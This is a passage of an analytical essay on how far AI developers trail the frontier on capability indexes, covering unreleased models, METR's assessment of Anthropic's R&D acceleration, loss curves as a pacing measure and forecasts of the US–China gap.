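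Reasoning alone could explain all of Moonshot's gain. Kimi K2 answered without reasoning at length first. Moonshot added reasoning in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, which scores 5.5 points more. Grok 4 was already a reasoning model. We can estimate the effect of reasoning from two versions of the same Qwen3 model, which Alibaba released on the same day in July 2025. The version that reasons scores 144.8 and the other 139.0, a difference of 5.7 points.

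Without those 5.7 points, Moonshot gained about 4.7 points in the nine months, slightly less than xAI. The 5.7 figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from one pair of models, but DeepSeek gained a similar 6.6 points between V3 and R1. By April 2026 Moonshot had already made this one-off gain, and nobody could tell from its scores whether it would keep pace without another.

The gains continued for at least one more generation, with Kimi K3 adding another 6.3 points in under three months. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's announcement, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, and that better design, training methods and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale. That efficiency gain is modest for a year, since Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold annually. If the two figures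 measure roughly the same thing, much of K3's improvement must have come from more compute.

xAI's next model did worse. Grok 4.5, released eight days before Kimi K3, scores 153.9 and was 209 days behind. Over the full year, xAI gained 7.0 points, less than half as much as the frontier, and Moonshot gained 16.8.

### Meta and Google

Meta released nothing better than Llama 4 Maverick for a year, so by 7 April 2026 its lag had grown to 572 days. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that scores 152.6, and the lag fell to 141 days. Given the margin of error, it could have been as short as 34 days.

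Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July and gained 1.8 points, while the frontier gained 3.9. Meta's lag on release day was back to 210 days. The update was small, so it would be harsh to conclude that Meta had failed again. But Muse Spark shows only that Meta could catch up, not yet that it can keep pace.

Google's best model in May 2023, PaLM 2-L, scores 114.7, 11.5 points below GPT-4. Google first passed GPT-4's level in this data with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out, though the data has no score for Gemini Ultra. Google was lucky in its timing, because the frontier rose by only 2.6 points in those 14 months. At the pace of the past two years, it would have risen by about 16.

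Google briefly held first place twice in 2025, both times after a large gain. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google released several cheaper Flash models but nothing that scored higher. By 2 August it was 234 days behind, further behind than Moonshot.

The table compares each company's gain with the frontier's over the same period. The scores come from Epoch AI's September data, and the gains and lags are calculated from them.

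| Company | Period | Company's gain | Frontier's gain | Lag at start | Lag at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 to Grok 4.5 (July 2025 to July 2026) | 7.0 | 15.0 | 84 days | 209 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 (July 2025 to July 2026) | 16.8 | 15.0 | 207 days | 133 days |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark (April 2025 to April 2026) | 19.5 | 13.9 | 206 days | 141 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1 (April to July 2026) | 1.8 | 3.9 | 141 days | 210 days |
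| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro (March to November 2025) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro to 2 August 2026 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 0 | 234 days |

In July, scaling01 wrote that Google was already behind the Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis' index and that its trend didn't look good. Mantell and Stewart reported that by 23 October Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, at 166 points on a later version of the scale. Fable 5.1 had reached the frontier on 1 September, so Google's lag was down to about seven weeks. A company that goes eight months without a major release looks as if it has stopped competing, but one new model can change that. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, but Claude Fable 5.2 has raised the record to 174.

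By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index at the start of December. xAI and Meta also have newer models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder 1.0. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Muse Wonder scored 6% and Grok 4.7 scored 5%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.8% for the top model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and zero for Kimi K3. xAI and Meta can therefore compete with OpenAI on at least one kind of work, but the test is a poor measure of how far any company lags in general, since GPT-6 Astra ranks sixth on it.

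### What a company has to keep paying for

xAI shows that a big training run isn't enough. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for both models, put Grok 4's training at 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 came out 29 days later, scores three points more and used less than a seventh of the compute. Epoch AI also thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

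Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and training Grok 4 took roughly 170 times as many. xAI could get close to the frontier in 2025 by buying enough compute, but to repeat that with each generation it would have had to multiply the size of an already enormous training run or become much more efficient.

Efficiency gains come mostly from experiments, and AI companies use most of their compute on those rather than on final training runs. A follower can skip some experiments by copying published methods or distilling a stronger model, but not once it reaches the frontier and has nobody left to copy. A company that sets aside compute only for the final run may therefore match one generation of models but have no new methods for the next.

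A company also has to keep its researchers. The leading American companies pay more than Chinese ones, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and Epoch AI guesses that this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Meta went on a hiring spree after Llama 4. On 7 April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the results remained to be seen, and Meta released Muse Spark the next day. That fits the idea that Meta recovered by paying high salaries, although it also had a great deal of compute.

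Keeping pace also requires new training data. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Inkling came out in July 2026 and scores 148.7, half a point more than Kimi K2.5. A day later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores almost nine points more than either. Thinking Machines also had other data, so the near tie between Inkling and Kimi K2.5 may be a coincidence. But a company that relies on a rival's released model for data is always working from the rival's previous generation.

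All this takes money. NDTV reports that a Chinese startup, apparently Moonshot, had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, up from $200 million in April. That is rapid growth, but the leading American companies will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. According to thezvi, Moonshot has told investors that it plans to list in Hong Kong, which would let it spend more than it earns for a while. Its open weights make revenue harder to earn, since other companies can host the model and compete with Moonshot's own service.

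### The compute gap between the United States and China

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and the gap has not lastingly widened or narrowed. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the overall compute gap, which hasn't changed much either. Its figures are better for training runs than for total compute budgets, and the American advantage in training runs has grown, though not dramatically.

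Some people expect the gap to widen. American companies are spending more on data centres than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program cost at their peaks, while export controls keep the best chips out of China and Chinese chipmakers are behind. Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be growing. Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their research, so they could pull further ahead even if the ratio of their compute to their rivals' stayed the same. scaling01 adds that a country with more chips can run more copies of a model and run them faster, an advantage that benchmark scores don't reflect.

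Others expect Chinese companies to keep pace. They can rent foreign chips through cloud services, smuggle them or eventually buy better domestic ones, and China's latest Five-Year Plan suggests that the government wants to spend more on AI. The shortage of chips may also have made them more efficient. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company had to focus on fundamental research and efficiency because it couldn't simply scale up its compute.

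Chips are smuggled into China, but probably too few to close the gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, a fraction of the cost of one large American site. Richer companies can copy efficient methods, which weakens the case that efficiency will close the gap. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about later years, when Chinese chip production could matter more. That seems about right to me, although Kimi K3 shows that a follower can stay within a few months of the leaders despite having fewer chips.

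### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the images in a standard test, ImageNet, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Falling costs make it easier to match an earlier result, but they won't necessarily let everyone reach the frontier eventually.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that the same spending produces a better model. As a result, the biggest spenders discover new capabilities while poorer developers gain access to old ones.

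A simple example shows both effects. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever its effective compute, which is spending multiplied by efficiency, rises tenfold:

score = 10 × log₁₀(spending × efficiency) + a constant

If each tenfold increase in spending or efficiency adds 10 points to a model's score, a leader that spends $1 billion is 10 points ahead of a follower that spends $100 million. If efficiency then improves tenfold for both, the follower reaches the leader's old level, but the leader reaches a new high and the gap is still 10 points. If the leader also triples its spending, the gap grows to 14.8 points.

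Pilz and colleagues found that the largest investors had been raising their spending faster than everyone else. They also expect leaders to keep some of their best methods secret, which would widen the gap further.

Their argument has an important exception when performance has a ceiling, because the leader then gets little from further improvements while followers keep catching up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of money buys much of an advantage there now. A leader can still profit from a tiny advantage where only relative performance counts, as in algorithmic trading, or where customers find it hard to switch.

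The ECI record fits most of this. Followers have reached each old frontier level within months, and the frontier has advanced every time. xAI fits less well, because it spent heavily and still fell behind. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that compute doesn't guarantee a strong AI model without skilled researchers, but their own model leaves out researchers' skill, so it works better for groups of companies than for any single company.

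### The choice of metric

Whether a field has a ceiling can depend on how we measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by comparing a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a follower whose spending never grows. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so their effective compute rises exponentially, but the leader's rises faster.

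Let P(C) be the performance a developer gets from effective compute C, starting from C₀. The follower's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if, for any such a and b,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

A metric is "meek" if the follower ends up level with the leader, however much more the leader spends, and "mighty" if the gap doesn't vanish. Every metric with an upper limit is provably meek, as long as more compute never makes performance worse, because both developers approach the same highest value and the difference between them disappears. A metric without an upper limit is meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, provided its growth is reasonably regular.

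The same models can therefore converge on one metric and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the longest task that a model completes half the time has about

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

steps. Take a follower that gets 1% of steps wrong and a leader that gets 0.1% wrong. Later the follower reaches 0.1% and the leader 0.001%.

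| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right, at first | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Steps right, later | 99.9% | 99.999% | 0.1 points |
| Longest task, at first | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest task, later | 693 steps | 69,314 steps | 68,621 steps |

The follower would have nearly caught up for users who check the model's work every few steps, but it would have fallen hopelessly behind for those who want to hand over a month-long project.

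Published figures also disagree about whether trailing models are catching up. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which can't go above 100, but never on the ECI, which has no upper limit. Changing an index's tests can also change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index in October, with harder and more private tests, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from three points to 12.

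The theorem is about the very long run, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that even on a meek metric the gap grows before it shrinks. Policymakers may not be able to wait for it to shrink. Export controls, for example, would only delay a rival on a meek metric, but a delay of several years might be all a government wanted. Some dangers depend on when a follower crosses a fixed threshold, such as having a model that can reliably run a phishing campaign. A leader's further progress offers little protection against these dangers unless it improves the defences.

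The assumption of a fixed budget is the weakest part of the argument for today's followers. Moonshot's training compute nearly doubled in the about six months between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If a follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's, the gap on a scale like the ECI stays constant. Fogelson and colleagues also note that leaders can keep raising their spending exponentially only if their revenue keeps up. If it doesn't, the compute gap could shrink.

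### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

A follower that stays the same number of months behind the frontier can still fall further behind in points if the frontier speeds up. A steady four-month lag is a gap of 5 points if the frontier gains 15 points a year and 10 points if it gains 30.

When the frontier speeds up, a follower's score gap widens gradually. Suppose the frontier goes from gaining 15 points a year to 30, with a follower four months behind. For the next four months, the follower repeats the frontier's earlier, slower progress, gaining 5 points while the frontier gains 10. Its score gap doubles from 5 points to 10, although its lag is still four months. After that, the follower has to double its pace to stay four months behind. If it continues at 15 points a year instead, its lag grows to ten months over the following year and the gap to 25 points.

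The frontier's pace on the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, around the time that companies began to concentrate on reasoning and reinforcement learning. At today's pace of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points, compared with a little over 4 at the earlier pace. To stay seven months behind throughout, Chinese companies would have had to nearly double their own pace, and their score gap would still have almost doubled.

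It could happen again, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The score gap would widen before a follower's lag in months grew, because the lag reflects how fast the frontier was moving when it passed the follower's level.

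## How far do unreleased models change the picture?

A lag in months normally runs from the day the leader released a model. By then its staff may have been using the model for months, and a few chosen customers may have had it too. The release date is the right starting point for anyone buying the best available model, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know when a company first had a model that could find serious security flaws.

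### Three dates for one model

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to the model's technical documentation, cited by scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, though possibly not to the exact version that Anthropic later tested. Anthropic announced the model and opened it to selected partners on 7 April. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after the staff got access to Mythos Preview.

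How much unreleased models matter depends on the follower. The lag of Amazon's Ergo is measured from Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, while Kimi K3's is measured from GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. The table shows the backward lags of Ergo and Kimi K3 on release day, assuming that Mythos Preview was at least as good as Fable 5 from the start.

| Date used for Anthropic's model | Ergo's lag | Kimi K3's lag |
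|---|---|---|
| 9 June (general release of Fable 5) | 175 days | 133 days |
| 7 April (Mythos Preview announced) | 238 days | 133 days |
| 24 February (staff access) | 280 days | 142 days |

Ergo's lag grows from under six months to more than nine. Kimi K3's lag hardly changes, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, a better model than K3, only nine days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.4 Pro before its release too, so 142 days may still understate K3's lag.

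The forward lag is also longer when counted from internal access instead of release. Moonshot passed Fable 5's level on the Progress Index with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reached customers on 23 October, 136 days after Fable 5's release and 241 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

Counting unreleased models can also change which company was in the lead. Among publicly released models, OpenAI led the ECI from December 2025 until Fable 5 came out. If we count Mythos Preview from its announcement on 7 April, OpenAI's lead ended two months earlier. But 16 days after that announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about as high as the estimates for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 Pro must have been nearly finished by 7 April, so comparing Anthropic's unreleased model with OpenAI's released ones doesn't show that Anthropic was ahead.

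### How big the jump was

Anthropic measures its models on AECI, its own version of the ECI. AECI adapts Epoch AI's method and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year. By the company's calculations, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend, or

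12 × 5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months

ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public nine days later, was only about one point above the same trend. Anyone following Anthropic's public models that April would have seen nothing unusual.

scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to Epoch AI's scale and got 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Two other estimates that scaling01 cites came to 161 and 161.5. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three conversions depend on Anthropic's own results. Fable 5's score of about 160 on the version of the ECI then in use is better support, if the two models really are comparable.

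Later figures from Anthropic suggest that they are. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's charts, gives both models the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. The charts also include three models that Anthropic had not released by early December.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
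|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In August, Anthropic's best unreleased model was 5.9 AECI points ahead of Fable 5, the best Claude model the public could use. In November the difference was 6.9 points, even though Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2. If AECI scores are now rising at twice the old pace, 6.9 points is about three months of progress.

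### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a closer look at Anthropic, where it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

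METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. The main public evidence is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

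Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The public models alone are consistent with that explanation. Including the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9.

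The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The public evidence doesn't show which is right, so the doubling isn't proof that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research, though it is very unsure of the figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if this is right, researchers' work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

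Progress also depends on computing. If that grows at its old rate, Cotra estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In her simple model, researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With no extra computing, labour has to become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. Productivity has to rise further as the easy discoveries run out, so Cotra guesses about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 from using internal models. Such self-reports are weak evidence, but they show why an unreleased model can matter to the race even if no customer ever uses it. A company that uses its best unreleased model for research may get its next model sooner, and rivals can't buy access to the one it is using.

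### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Cotra, the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

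The explanation is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from knowing which methods had worked. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had already told METR more than it told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but also thought those models might already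 have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why loss curves don't show who leads

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some of their own measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, so that AI doesn't advance faster than they can understand and monitor it. He accepted that publishing the numbers would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

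To measure loss, a developer gives a model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability that the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. At 80%, the loss is 0.22. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss.

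A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses code from its own codebase. Anthropic uses different data and units, so GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2's 0.237 can't show which model is better.

A model's loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

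We can still compare each company with its own past. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026. These are signs that both companies have got better at pretraining, but OpenAI's models have not improved seven times as fast overall. 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in ECI scores.

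Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, 0.876, but scored only 137, 12 points below o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan regards loss as a guide to the least a model can do, not the most.

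Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every company. That would solve the problem of different texts, but not that of later training. Companies could also manipulate the result if a limit were based on it. For example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

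AECI does include later training, and it puts Fable 5.2 three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. Anthropic also has no AECI score for the unreleased model that OpenAI included in its loss curve. Anthropic's score of 186.3 therefore shows that it has a model much better than Fable 5.2, but doesn't establish whether that model is better than OpenAI's best.

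To compare the two companies' unreleased models, an outsider would have to test them under the same conditions. This may become possible, because both companies have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to 机器之心.

### Do followers hold models back too?

It would be unfair to count the leader's model from the day its staff got it and the follower's from the day the public did, as the table for Ergo and Kimi K3 does. The follower's staff also had its model before release. If we count both from the day their developers first had them,

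lag between developers = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If both companies hold a model back for six weeks, the public lag is accurate. In Ergo's case, the lag stays at 175 days only if Amazon also held its model back for 105 days. If Amazon held it back for only 30 days, the lag is 250 days.

There is little public evidence about how long followers hold finished models before releasing them. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, Moonshot was still training K3 after 9 June and so held the finished model for less than 37 days. scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could make the real gap about a month longer than the public one, but that figure is a guess.

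Leaders may also delay most releases by only weeks. In August, Anthropic had a model that beat Fable 5.1, so the public may have got a model at that level only days after the company did. In September, it had one that beat Fable 5.2, 40 to 69 days before Fable 5.2 came out. Mythos Preview's 105-day delay looks unusual, and the public waited only 58 days for a model of about the same level, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

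A correction of weeks makes little difference to Ergo's lag but a large one to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, which was only 52 days when customers first got the model. In 105 days, Anthropic would gain about four AECI points at its old pace and nearly eight at twice that pace.

When a leader starts holding its models back for longer, followers look closer even if they haven't improved any faster. scaling01 suspects this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success, because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models while the legal position was uncertain. Anthropic's latest delay, however, gives followers a real chance to catch up, because it delays the next model's development as well as its release. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

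## How well can future leads be forecast?

Many forecasts about AI are too vague to check, but several from the summer of 2026 named both an index and a date. They were wrong, some too early and others too late. One predicted that open-weight models would draw level by December, while analysts at about the same time expected Chinese companies to take until 2027 to match a model that they matched on one index in October.

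### A lag of zero on 3 December

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 22 June 2026) measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin doubted this and repeated the analysis on all 18 benchmarks and indexes that Artificial Analysis provides. The average lag was just under five months and had barely changed over time. On the coding index, it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the others it had grown moderately.

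On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind on the Progress Index. The falling line had therefore underestimated the gap by three months and the flat one had overestimated it by nearly two, although neither forecast was about that index.

On the index Dborin did use, the falling line looked much better in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model 55 points. Willison lists Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, at 58. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so Moonshot was less than two months behind. Then Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 on the new version, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, but Fable 5.2 has since raised the gap to 18 to 19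 points by scoring 65.

Dborin started from a chart already circulating on Twitter. People share charts with striking trends more often than dull ones, so a trend found this way is likely to be steeper than a typical one.

The slope is also very uncertain. Raschka's figures show how far behind several well-known open-weight models were on the day their weights came out. Lines drawn from each of three earlier models to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind, reach zero lag on very different dates.

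| Line starts at | Lag at release | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days | 2047 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | July 2028 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | Mid-2027 |

Dborin's line used more data than this and should be steadier. But the time until the lag reaches zero is the current lag divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. If a two-month lag shrinks by a third of a month each month, it disappears in six months. At half that rate, it takes a year.

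The biggest problem is that nothing was pushing the lag all the way to zero. Followers gain a lot from copying and distillation when they are far behind, and less as they get closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. Suppose the leader gains v points a month, the follower's own research adds a points, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap:

change in gap per month = v − a − δ × gap

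The gap stops shrinking when it reaches (v − a) / δ. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year (v), the follower's own research adds seven (a), and copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month (δ), which is Gan's figure. The gap then settles at 5.5 points, or nearly five months of the leader's progress. A straight line fitted while the gap was still shrinking would have wrongly predicted that it would vanish. In this model, the gap vanishes only if the follower's own research adds points at least as fast as the leader gains them.

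### When will a Chinese model reach 161?

Forecasting when a follower will reach a fixed score should be easier, because the leader's later releases can't affect it. In July, scaling01 projected when Chinese developers would reach 161 on the ECI, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The table's current scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September.

| Trend extended | Central date | 90% band | Best score by 1 September |
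|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese developers | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 152.0 (GLM-5.2) |

The central dates are inconsistent. If Moonshot reaches 161 in December, a Chinese developer will have reached it in December, but the central date for a Chinese developer is March. The bands overlap, so a date in January would fit all three rows.

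None of the central dates had arrived by 5 December, but Moonshot may have got there early. Kimi K3.1 Pro is too new for the September data. If Moonshot kept to scaling01's estimate of 13.8 points a year after Kimi K3, the new model would have scored

157.3 + 13.8 × 99 / 365 ≈ 161.1

when customers first got it on 23 October. That is two months before the central date for Moonshot, and about as close to the threshold as it could be.

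The Artificial Analysis result suggests a higher ECI score. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and those models scored 164 and 166 on a later version of the ECI. But the Artificial Analysis index also ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the ECI. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 that improved most on repeated coding, tool use and debugging. The Artificial Analysis index gives such tests a large weight, so the gain on the ECI could be smaller. Moonshot seems more likely than not to have passed 161, but confirming this would require an ECI score.

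Even then, someone would have to decide whether the target was a score of 161 or the level of ability Mythos Preview had shown. When scaling01 made the projection, Claude Fable 5 scored about 160, one point below the target. In the September data it scores 162.5, so the ability that 161 represented is now nearer 163.5. At its old pace, Moonshot would reach 163.5 around 26 December, almost exactly when scaling01 projected. The forecast was therefore about right if the target was Mythos Preview's level, but two months too slow if it was a score of 161.

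EconoTimes reported in late November that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, might be delayed from November into 2027 because of American limits on advanced computing.

Less formal forecasts depended heavily on that week's releases. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Fortune reported that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. By contrast, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". Moonshot passed Fable 5's level on the Progress Index in October.

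*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that by October people in China were asking whether the country's models were finished. 佘 writes that Chinese developers had released only cheaper "Flash" models since late July, but this is an overstatement. Epoch AI's data include Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and a new DeepSeek V4 Pro from August, both within about two points of Kimi K3. Commentators seem to have mistaken an ordinary wait for a decline, since a follower's lag always grows between its best releases.

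scaling01's projection that Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 may never get a clear answer. The same trend lines had Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027. Both projections used a version of the index that Artificial Analysis has since replaced, and the new version shows a much wider gap. To check them fairly, someone would have to run the old tests on new models.

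Forecasts of the frontier itself have held up better. Using data from 1 September, Epoch AI's trend predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, and GPT-6 Astra came out that day with 166. For early November, the trend predicted about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of that interval. However, the scale had changed since the forecast, and Fable 5.1's score had risen by two points without any change to the model. Subtracting those two points puts Fable 5.2 at 172, inside the interval but still about three and a half months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI didn't have to predict which company would make the record-breaking model, which is harder.

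### Betting on the best model

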